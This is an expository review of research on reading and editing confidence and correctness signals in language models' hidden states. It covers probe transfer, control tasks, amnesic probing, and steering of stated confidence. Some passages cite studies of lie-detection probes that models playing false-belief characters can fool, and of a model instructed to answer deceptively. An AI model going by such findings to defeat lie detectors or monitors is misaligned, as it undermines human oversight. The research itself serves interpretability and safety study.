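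In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected to methods that learn without correctness labels, such as the one Burns and colleagues introduced. Any yes-or-no property of the question can minimise that method's loss. For example, a probe would have zero loss if it gave "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question contained the word "banana", and did the reverse otherwise.

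The problem also appeared in experiments. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. Two unsupervised methods then mostly detected the added word, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. A third, from Burns and colleagues, learned the added word in many of its training runs. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, all three methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

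Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. A random word can't help such a probe, because it is unrelated to the labels. But a labelled probe can be misled by a feature that correlates with the labels in its training data, and a character's beliefs may be such a feature. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight lie-detection probes they tested failed, particularly when the test compared correct and incorrect answers given under the same character prompt.

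### Topic, difficulty and format

More ordinary features, such as topic, can mislead a probe too. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 geography questions right and 30 of 100 law questions. A probe that detects only the topic, and scores every geography answer above every law answer, has an AUROC of 0.81 across all 200 questions but does no better than guessing within either topic. Difficulty can mislead a probe in the same way if hard questions share a recognisable feature, such as rare names.

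Holding out a whole topic or dataset exposes this. If the test contains only medical questions, a topic detector gives them all roughly the same score, and its AUROC drops to about 0.5. Splitting the questions at random doesn't expose it, because both topics then appear in training and in testing. *Latent Undertow* (2026) holds out each of 29 datasets in turn to test probes that classify intent rather than confidence. The results suggest that the probes had learned a mixture of intent and features peculiar to the training datasets.

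Researchers can also measure difficulty and include it in the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses categories of question with accuracies of 62%, 33% and 20%. A hidden-state probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline built from the prompt, which is within the variation between test splits. Comparing two answers to the same question is a stricter test, because topic and difficulty are then identical. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to what difficulty already predicted across different questions, but they still helped to separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Difficulty can therefore explain much,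 but not all, of a probe's success.

The format of the answers may matter as well. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 multiple-choice science questions and averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to get a direction. On new questions from the same benchmark, choosing the option furthest along this direction was 10 to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most probable one. They then had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to pick one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% from ordinary generation. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the poor result to format, because the science answers were short phrases and the generated ones were often full sentences. But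 the subject had also changed, and the model was now judging its own answers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of format.

### Training on several datasets

Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA, the set of common misconceptions, and tested them on science questions (SciQ), factual claims (FEVER) and CommonsenseQA. They then trained probes on three of the datasets at once and tested them on the fourth. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three test datasets. For comparison, the last column gives the average for probes trained on the test dataset itself. Those probes used eight dimensions, while the others used five.

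| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three other datasets | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.704 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |

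Readouts trained on one dataset scored 0.39 to 0.66. Joint training gave 0.73 to 0.91 in the five larger models and barely helped the GPT-2 models. The larger models are also the only ones tuned to follow instructions, so the results don't show whether size or tuning makes the difference.

Part of the failure comes from overfitting to the training dataset. When Cho and colleagues compressed Qwen2 7B's hidden states to five dimensions before fitting the probe on TruthfulQA, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ and from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA.

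On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, whereas probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.99. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the two datasets having different correctness directions, with a cosine of only 0.08 between them. But an unrelated direction would normally score about 0.5, so a score of 0.18 suggests that whatever the TruthfulQA probe measures is more common in HaluEval's wrong answers than in its right ones.

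Training a probe on two tasks jointly could help because the probe finds a direction that both tasks share, or because it combines directions that each work on only one task. For example, hidden states might have three entries, s, a and b, where correct answers have a higher s on every task, a higher a only on task A, and a higher b only on task B. A probe trained on A alone may rely mostly on a and fail on B, even though s would have worked. A probe trained on both tasks might use s, or it might equally use the sum a + b. Either probe does well on A and B, so only testing on a third task can distinguish them.

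This is why good results on every training task don't prove that a probe has found a shared direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on all of its domains did well on all of them, and takes this as evidence of directions that hold across domains, but a combination like a + b could also do well on all of them. The same paper rightly points out that a shared direction can exist even when transfer is poor, as happened with the probe that relied on a.

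Cho and colleagues' test is more informative because it leaves the test dataset out of the training data. The result supports the idea that at least these question-answering datasets share a direction. However, when SciQ was the test dataset, the training data included CommonsenseQA and FEVER, which probably resemble it more than TruthfulQA does. A probe trained on CommonsenseQA alone might have done nearly as well, so the gain may come more from the training data's similarity to SciQ than from its variety.

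### How orthogonal are the directions?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes on three models' own answers to questions from seven datasets. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer to or from other datasets. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59).

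"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for a cosine of up to 0.5. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.4 is considerable overlap. Noise also lowers the cosine. If two probes estimate the same direction, each with an independent random error as large as the direction itself, their cosine is about 0.5. Two probes can even have a cosine of zero and use the same information. For example, if two entries of the hidden state are always equal, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal but give every answer the same score.

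Armstrong and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 1.5B include a real example of this. The directions for science and biology questions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the science direction improved accuracy on biology by 20 percentage points over the model's own probabilities, while the direction from the biology examples brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that the small biology set gave a noisy estimate. If so, the low cosine is weak evidence about how the model represents correctness.

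The transfer tests are stronger evidence. Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever dataset they held out. Replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small networks didn't help, and no weighted sum of the other six probes matched one trained on the target task. They also found that adding up separately trained probes works about as well as joint training. They read this as a sign of orthogonality, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because adding up seven identical probes would work just as well.

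The conflict with Cho and colleagues may come from the data. They pair a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so a probe can't use difficulty to tell them apart. Azizian and colleagues mark one generated answer per question, so a probe can learn which questions are hard, and what makes a question hard in mathematics has little to do with what makes one hard in biology. They also use a wider range of tasks. But detectors trained on generated answers can sometimes transfer. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that a detector trained on any one of four datasets worked well on the others, with the layer fixed in advance so that the test data couldn't influence the choice.

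Choosing a probe's cut-off for a new task is also difficult. Azizian and colleagues wanted to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers. The default cut-off accepted 34% of them on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A cautious method that set the cut-off using the other tasks lowered the average to 9%, but accepted only 24% of the right answers.

### From French to other languages

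In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tested whether a probe transfers between languages on the same task. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the same short questions in six languages and used GPT-4.1 to mark the answers. Their probe is a logistic regression on a learned weighted average of all layers. They trained it on French and applied it unchanged to the other five languages, then compared it with probes trained on each of those languages.

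These are the results for Llama on MKQA, a set of factual questions, with the probe reading the last token of the answer:

| Language | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own-language probe | ECE, French probe | ECE, own-language probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Polish | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Russian | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
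| Japanese | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The loss in AUROC averaged about 0.05 across both models, two datasets and the five new languages. The worst case was Qwen3 on Japanese MKQA, where the French probe scored 0.64 and a probe trained on Japanese scored 0.87. A probe trained on English reached 0.78 there, so the choice of training language matters.

In Spanish and Japanese, the probe on Llama could still rank answers, but its calibration became much worse, as in the invented example. Kyriakou and colleagues found that, across all pairs of languages, ranking varied mostly with linguistic distance, while calibration depended more on whether the model was about equally accurate in both languages. A change in accuracy can worsen calibration even if the hidden states don't shift. Suppose half of all answers in one language are right, including 80% of those scored 0.8. In a language where only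 20% of answers are right, the same probe's 0.8 scores would go to answers that are right only 50% of the time. But this doesn't explain the Spanish result, because Llama's accuracy was similar in French (27%) and Spanish (24%). A shift in the probe's sums is a more likely cause there.

The signal comes mainly from the middle layers. Removing them from the average made the French probe worse in other languages, while removing late layers sometimes helped, probably because late layers contain more French-specific information. The learned weights alone are weak evidence, since a probe that weighted all layers equally did about as well. But removing layers from that probe also pointed to the middle layers.

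The model's own output sometimes beats the transferred probe. For Qwen3 on MKQA, the average token probability of the answer ranked answers better than the probe in English, Polish and Japanese, with an AUROC of 0.81 in Japanese, though its calibration was very poor in every language. The probe's transfer shows that languages share a signal that predicts correctness, as Shelmanov and colleagues' added heads also suggest. But because the datasets contain the same questions in each language, a probe could also transfer by detecting difficult subjects rather than by evaluating the answer.

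Noisier input has received less attention. According to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), Haller and colleagues found in 2025 that truthfulness probes are sensitive to typing errors and paraphrases. Cho and colleagues' probe worked well on reworded answers, but those answers came from the dataset it was trained on and kept that dataset's format.

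## What can a readout not show while the model is left unchanged?

Even a probe that worked on every task and in every language wouldn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared linear probes to thermometers because they measure a network without influencing it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's success doesn't show what the model does with the same information. Early studies mostly assumed that the model used it.

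### Two models that no probe can tell apart

Imagine two models, A and B, with the same weights up to a certain layer. They produce identical hidden states there, each with two entries, h₁ and h₂. From this state, each model computes a score, then answers the question if the score is above 0 and says "I don't know" otherwise. But the weights after this layer differ:

score in A = h₁

score in B = h₂

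A probe estimates confidence from the first entry as σ(h₁). The last two columns show the effect of setting that entry to 0.

| Hidden state | Would the answer be correct? | Probe | A's score | B's score | A's score, h₁ deleted | B's score, h₁ deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | yes | 0.95 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | no | 0.27 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
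| (−3, −3) | no | 0.05 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Models A and B both answer the first two questions and decline the others. Their hidden states and labels are also the same, so every probe, linear or not, gives the same result on both. Deleting h₁ makes A decline every question but doesn't change B's behavior. Activations alone therefore can't show whether a model uses the information a probe reads.

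Deleting the first entry, h₁, shows that B doesn't use that entry, but it doesn't show that B makes no use of information about correctness. B still uses the same information, which it gets from the second entry.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One internal unit holds x + y, a second holds x + y + z, and a third holds z. The output copies the second unit and ignores the others, but probes on the first and third would suggest that the network adds x and y and then adds z. To reveal this by patching, a researcher gives the network 1, 2 and 3 and replaces the first unit's value with 9, its value for 4, 5 and 6. A network that worked in two stages would now output 9 + 3 = 12, but this one still outputs 6.

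Real models can also perform alike but differ internally. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained five copies of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, in each of two sizes, varying only the random seed. The copies did about equally well on three language tasks, but tests of how their internal vectors associate certain concepts sometimes gave opposite results. This is a reason to limit conclusions about internals to the particular copy examined, although the tests did not measure what the models use.

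### Deleting everything a linear probe can find

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the deletion test to grammatical information in BERT. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, and removed the directions it used from the hidden states. They repeated this with new probes, each trained on what was left, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The repetition matters because a model may hold the same information in several places, as A and B do. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with the result of removing the same number of random directions.

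| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information. Comparing against the removal of random directions helps avoid the opposite mistake of assuming that the model uses any information whose removal does harm. Removing dependency information almost destroyed BERT's ability to predict words, but so did removing 738 random directions out of 768.

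The phrase result applies only to the last layer, and to a test in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start from the last layer lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing it from some middle layers also had an effect. A small effect can also mean the deletion was incomplete, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from early layers, later layers often recovered most of it.

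Probes sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's hidden states, which improved the model's handling of subject–verb agreement.

A model's mistakes can also provide evidence without any editing. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of trials where the model had chosen a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. The information didn't decide the output in those trials, but it may still have influenced it, for instance by raising the right answer's probability without making it the highest.

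If the goal is only to decide which answers to withhold, a probe that predicts errors is useful whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads.

### Did the model or the probe do the work?

A probe trained on labels might learn the task itself instead of reading a result the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with part-of-speech labels and ELMo, an older language model. In their control task, each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

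| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe, but it could have done nearly as well by memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because the word is easier to recognise there.

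*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unlike language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same label. A harder problem for confidence probes is that correctness belongs to a whole answer rather than a word, so the control has to be adapted. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to do this. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the differences between positions but breaks any other link between states and labels. On average, the real probes' AUROC was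 0.28 higher than the control's for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher for Qwen2.5 7B. A confidence probe could be tested the same way by shuffling the labels "correct" and "wrong" among questions of the same topic and difficulty.

The choice of control matters because purely random labels break every link between questions and labels at once, so even a probe that detects only a question's topic would beat them. High selectivity therefore doesn't establish that the representation encodes the property, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that it does. Selectivity also can't show whether the model uses the property, since it would be identical for models A and B.

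A successful probe also doesn't show that a model needed the property for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on past-tense sentences only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Tense couldn't help with this task, but a probe could still read it from one network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors. In a related test, starting from random word vectors instead lowered a probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

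### When a probe finds nothing

Belinkov quotes early papers that took low probe accuracy to mean that the information wasn't there. There are at least three other explanations.

A probe may score near chance because it has too few labels. With only ten correct and ten wrong test answers, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of 0.13, so a result of 0.5 doesn't rule out a moderately useful probe. With 500 of each, the standard error is 0.018. Too few training examples can also make a probe less accurate, as they did for Cho and colleagues' readout of GPT-2.

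A probe may miss information because it is at the wrong layer. Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. The error rate was 99% at the input and 31% at the last block they probed. The input already contained all the information the network had about each image, and later layers made it easier to read. A probe can also work better at an earlier layer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who could tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. In later layers, this information is either lost or no longer arranged so that a linear probe can read it.

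Finally, the model may encode the information nonlinearly. Suppose the hidden states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for correct answers, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for wrong ones. Every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but the product of the two entries is 1 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this distinction exact. They define information relative to a set V of allowed predictors:

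usable information = lowest average loss without the hidden state − lowest average loss with it

The loss is cross-entropy, and both minimums are over the predictors in V. In the example, half the answers are correct, so the loss without the hidden state is ln 2, or 0.69. A linear probe can't improve on this, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. Probes that can multiply the entries can achieve a loss approaching zero, so the usable information for them is 0.69. Xu and colleagues compare this to an encrypted message that contains a whole plan but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. If a later layer computes the product, a linear probe there will succeed. Processing can therefore create usable information, even though it can't add to the total information in its input.

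Under this definition, a claim that a hidden state "contains" something has to specify which decoder could read it. A linear probe may miss information that the model's later layers can decode, and a large network may extract information that those layers can't. In Xu and colleagues' error bounds, uncertainty about the estimate grows with the complexity of V and typically shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so a flexible probe that fails on a few hundred labels may just need more of them.

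A null result is more convincing if the same kind of probe, trained on the same layer with the same number of labels, can find another property known to be present. Absence is certain only in special cases, such as Mason and Anand's two possible worlds, where the model receives the same input in both worlds and so has the same hidden states.

### What weights and gradients add

Researchers can learn more without editing the model if they also examine the later layers. A gradient measures how much the output changes when each entry of the hidden state changes slightly. The gradient of the score is (1, 0) in model A and (0, 1) in model B, so it shows which entry each model uses. In a real model, where many layers may follow, the dot product of the gradient and a probe's direction gives the output's sensitivity to that direction. The Jacobian lens averages such gradients over many texts.

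A gradient describes only small changes around the current state. Suppose the output equals h₁ but is capped at 1, and h₁ is 3. The gradient is zero because a small change has no effect, yet setting h₁ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients partly solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual state. Here the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by h₁ gives 1, which matches the drop in output. Geiger and colleagues point out that this number has a clear causal meaning but doesn't show what a unit represents. If one unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2, and the network adds them, both get a value of 7 even though they represent different sums.

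The opposite error is to overrate a feature that is rarely active. Deleting a feature with a gradient of 2 but an activation of 0 changes nothing, while deleting one with a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 4 changes the output by about 2.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared gradients with actual deletions. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its hidden states at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then deleted 16 features at a time:

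| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including activation | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Gradient | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

Choosing features by gradient alone worked no better than choosing them by alignment with the probe. Neither ranking accounted for how active a feature was, so multiplying the gradient by the activation might have worked better. Deleting the probe's entire direction did change 18.1% of the model's answers. The experiment covers one layer of one model, but it shows why sensitivity can justify trying an edit but can't establish what the edit will do.

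### The best direction for reading can steer poorly

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a developer's instructions conflict with a user's, such as when the developer asks for structured data and the user asks for plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the developer in only about 10% of these conflicts. A linear probe predicted whose instructions the model would follow before it wrote anything, with 97% accuracy when both outcomes were weighted equally. A classifier given only the type of conflict and how the prompts were written reached 80%.

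The researchers then tried to make the model follow the developer by adding a vector to its hidden states at layer 12. They used four kinds of conflict and counted only coherent responses, because in one setting 98.3% of the output was repetitive loops.

| Direction added | Share of responses that followed the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| The direction that best separated the two outcomes | 0.156 |
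| Average of four probes, one per conflict | 0.530 |

The best direction for reading had almost no effect on compliance, while the average of four separate probes quadrupled it. None of the four had nearly as large an effect alone.

A probe's weights can differ from the direction that changes the model's behaviour because the probe also has to cancel unrelated variation. In the earlier example with six marked answers, the direction (1, −1) separated correct from wrong answers perfectly. But if the model's later layers used the sum of the two entries, adding (1, −1) would have no effect because it leaves that sum unchanged. The best-separating direction for the instruction conflicts came from a formula that makes the same kind of correction, so this may be part of the explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because a single probe trained on all four conflicts pointed in nearly the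 same direction as the average and still steered less well.

The result comes from one model, and the averaged direction failed in two of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction assignment. The successes show that adding this vector affects the model, but they do not establish that the same direction determines how the model resolves conflicts in ordinary use.

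## What happens when the confidence signal is edited?

Researchers can edit a confidence signal while the model runs and observe how the model's stated confidence and its answer change. In several experiments, edits greatly changed stated confidence. Attempts to turn wrong answers into right ones mostly failed, but some of these attempts were too weak to show much.

### Five kinds of edit

Suppose the hidden state at one token is (3, 1), and hidden states tend to lie further along the direction v = (1, 0) when the model states high confidence. The average state over many questions is (1, 2), and the state at the same position for another question is (−2, 4).

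| Edit | What the researcher does | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | adds 2v | (5, 1) |
| Erasure | removes the part along v | (0, 1) |
| Mean ablation | substitutes the average state | (1, 2) |
| Swapping | substitutes the other question's state | (−2, 4) |
| Patching | damages the input, then restores the original state | (3, 1) |

Steering tests whether a push along v changes the output, with a push of the same length in a random direction as a control. Erasure removes one or a few directions, while ablation removes the whole state, and both test whether the output depends on what was removed. Patching tests whether one state carries enough information to restore the original output after the rest of the input has lost that information. A swap tests whether a property such as confidence can carry over from one question to another. Researchers can also block attention to stop one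 token from drawing information from another.

### When does a model compute the confidence it states?

A model could produce a confidence rating in two ways. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, it computes confidence only once it reaches the request for a rating, by evaluating the question and answer at that point. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it computes confidence while producing the answer, stores the result in a hidden state, and retrieves it when asked.

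Kumaran and colleagues tested these hypotheses in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contains a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which the model writes its rating. The line break is the most informative position because the model has processed the answer by then but not the instructions. If an edit there changes the rating in a way specific to confidence, the model must have begun the relevant computation before it processed the instructions.

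These are the layers at which edits had their main effects:

| Edit | At the line break | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | layers 21–25 | layers 30–35 |
| Patching | layer 25, partial recovery | after layer 30, nearly full recovery |
| Mean ablation | layer 25, partial disruption | after layer 30, partial disruption |
| Swapping | layer 26 | later layers |

Steering towards high confidence raised the ratings, and steering towards low confidence lowered them. In the patching test, Kumaran and colleagues chose questions with high ratings and replaced the answer's token vectors with averages from 100 other trials, which reduced the ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original state at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence. Restoring it at the final colon in a late layer recovered nearly all of it, which is unsurprising because the model computes the rating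 directly from that position's last hidden state.

The swaps test whether the state at the line break holds the content of the answer rather than confidence. When a high-confidence question received the state from a low-confidence one, the rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much smaller effects, although they also brought in the content of a different answer. The state could still hold something other than confidence, such as how familiar the subject is, that later layers convert into a rating, because a swap would then have the same effect.

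None of the edits had an effect at the token immediately after the line break, although a probe could read both confidence and correctness from the hidden states there. A probe can therefore read the same information at two neighbouring tokens within one model and one prompt, but edits at only one of them change the rating.

### How the information reaches the rating

To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention from the final colon to the question and answer. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked attention to the control token after the line break. They took this as evidence against the just-in-time hypothesis. But with the same prompt, blocking attention to the line break also had no effect beyond the control, even though the other experiments show that the line break matters. Information from the line break could have reached the colon indirectly,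 through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between them, and so could information from the question and answer.

A shorter prompt, which asked for a number from 0 to 9, gave a clearer result. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break now changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Blocking its attention to the question and answer still changed only about 10%, as in the control. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect peaked earlier, at layers 22 to 28. This order fits information moving from the answer to the line break and then to the rating. However, about four in five ratings stayed the same under each of these two line-break blocks, so this can't be the only route. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism in their experiments, but not the only one.

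The main pattern also appeared with a 0-to-100 scale, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping again pointed to the line break, but ablating that position alone had no visible effect. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to copies of the information in the tokens of the written reasoning.

### More than token probabilities, but no more accurate

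Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's stated confidence is more than a readout of token probabilities, and that the model carries out a separate, second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the model's confidence ratings, while hidden states at the line break explained 38% at layer 40 (another analysis in the same paper gives about 75%). Edits at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes its first answer token, had no effect on the ratings.

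The evidence supports a computation of stated confidence that is separate from the token probabilities, but this did not make stated confidence a better predictor of correctness. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average log-probability. The comparison also leaves out a readout of all the logits, which might explain more of the variation.

### Turning down overconfidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) edited the later stage of this process, at the token just before the rating. They had two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The ratings were much too high. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity, Llama's calibration error was 0.570.

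To find the parts of the model responsible, they took wrong answers and replaced each one in the prompt with the correct answer. They kept the questions on which this sharply lowered the model's preference for high ratings, which they measured as

mean logit of six high ratings − mean logit of six low ratings

The score for each connection between two components was the change in its signal multiplied by the preference's average sensitivity to that signal. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reduced the preference by 74% to 79%. Most of the components that mattered were in the middle and late layers. Within each model, mostly the same components mattered on all three datasets.

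The researchers then steered the ten highest-scoring components. For each component, they calculated the average difference in output between the original prompts and those with the substituted answer, then subtracted α times that difference from the component's output. The table compares the calibration error at the best value of α with that of Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and fits a logistic regression on graded answers to predict correctness from the ratings.

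| Model and dataset | No correction | Steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Steering reduced the error considerably, but Platt scaling did better in all four cases, even though the comparison gave steering an advantage. Zhao and colleagues chose the best steering strength using the same questions they scored it on, whereas they tested Platt scaling on questions it hadn't used. They say they did not aim to beat such methods, and they take the improvement as further evidence that these components produce the high ratings.

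An edit can improve calibration without making the model better at recognising its mistakes. When a model is overconfident almost everywhere, lowering all its ratings reduces the calibration error. For Llama on PopQA, increasing α from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, so the stronger edit probably removed some of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

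A control experiment suggests that these components respond little to whether an answer is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". On average, the preference for high ratings fell by 8.5 when the researchers replaced answers like this with the truth ("politician"), by 7.7 with a plausible error ("priest") and by 8.7 with something unrelated ("board game"). The model favoured high ratings for its own answer, and replacing that answer weakened the preference even when the replacement was correct. The researchers had selected questions on which the correct answer lowered confidence, so this result describes the circuit they edited but may not describe the model's ratings in general.

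The components that affect the rating also differ from those that affect the answer. On the same questions, the top ten components for each had only about three in common. This helps explain how an edit could change one without changing the other.

### Steering from wrong answers to right ones

In the experiments on ratings, the answer was already in the prompt, so no edit could correct it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to change the answer itself. They asked seven models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 7B, the same 500 trivia questions. For each model, they took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers and added it at the last prompt token, in the layer where a probe worked best. They tried three strengths in each direction.

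The edit did not correct a single wrong answer in any model at any strength. An exact zero is suspicious, because Qwen2.5 7B got about 180 of the questions wrong and even random disturbance should occasionally produce a right answer. The count stayed at zero when the researchers sampled answers instead of always taking the most probable token. They don't report how often the edit changed an answer at all or what happened with random directions, so the edit may have been too weak to have much effect.

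The direction also predicted errors only weakly, with probe AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, so it is not promising for correcting them. Output confidence predicted errors better in the five models with at least 410 million parameters, by up to 0.101 according to the paper's table (its text gives 0.157).

### Four attempts to repair a chain of reasoning

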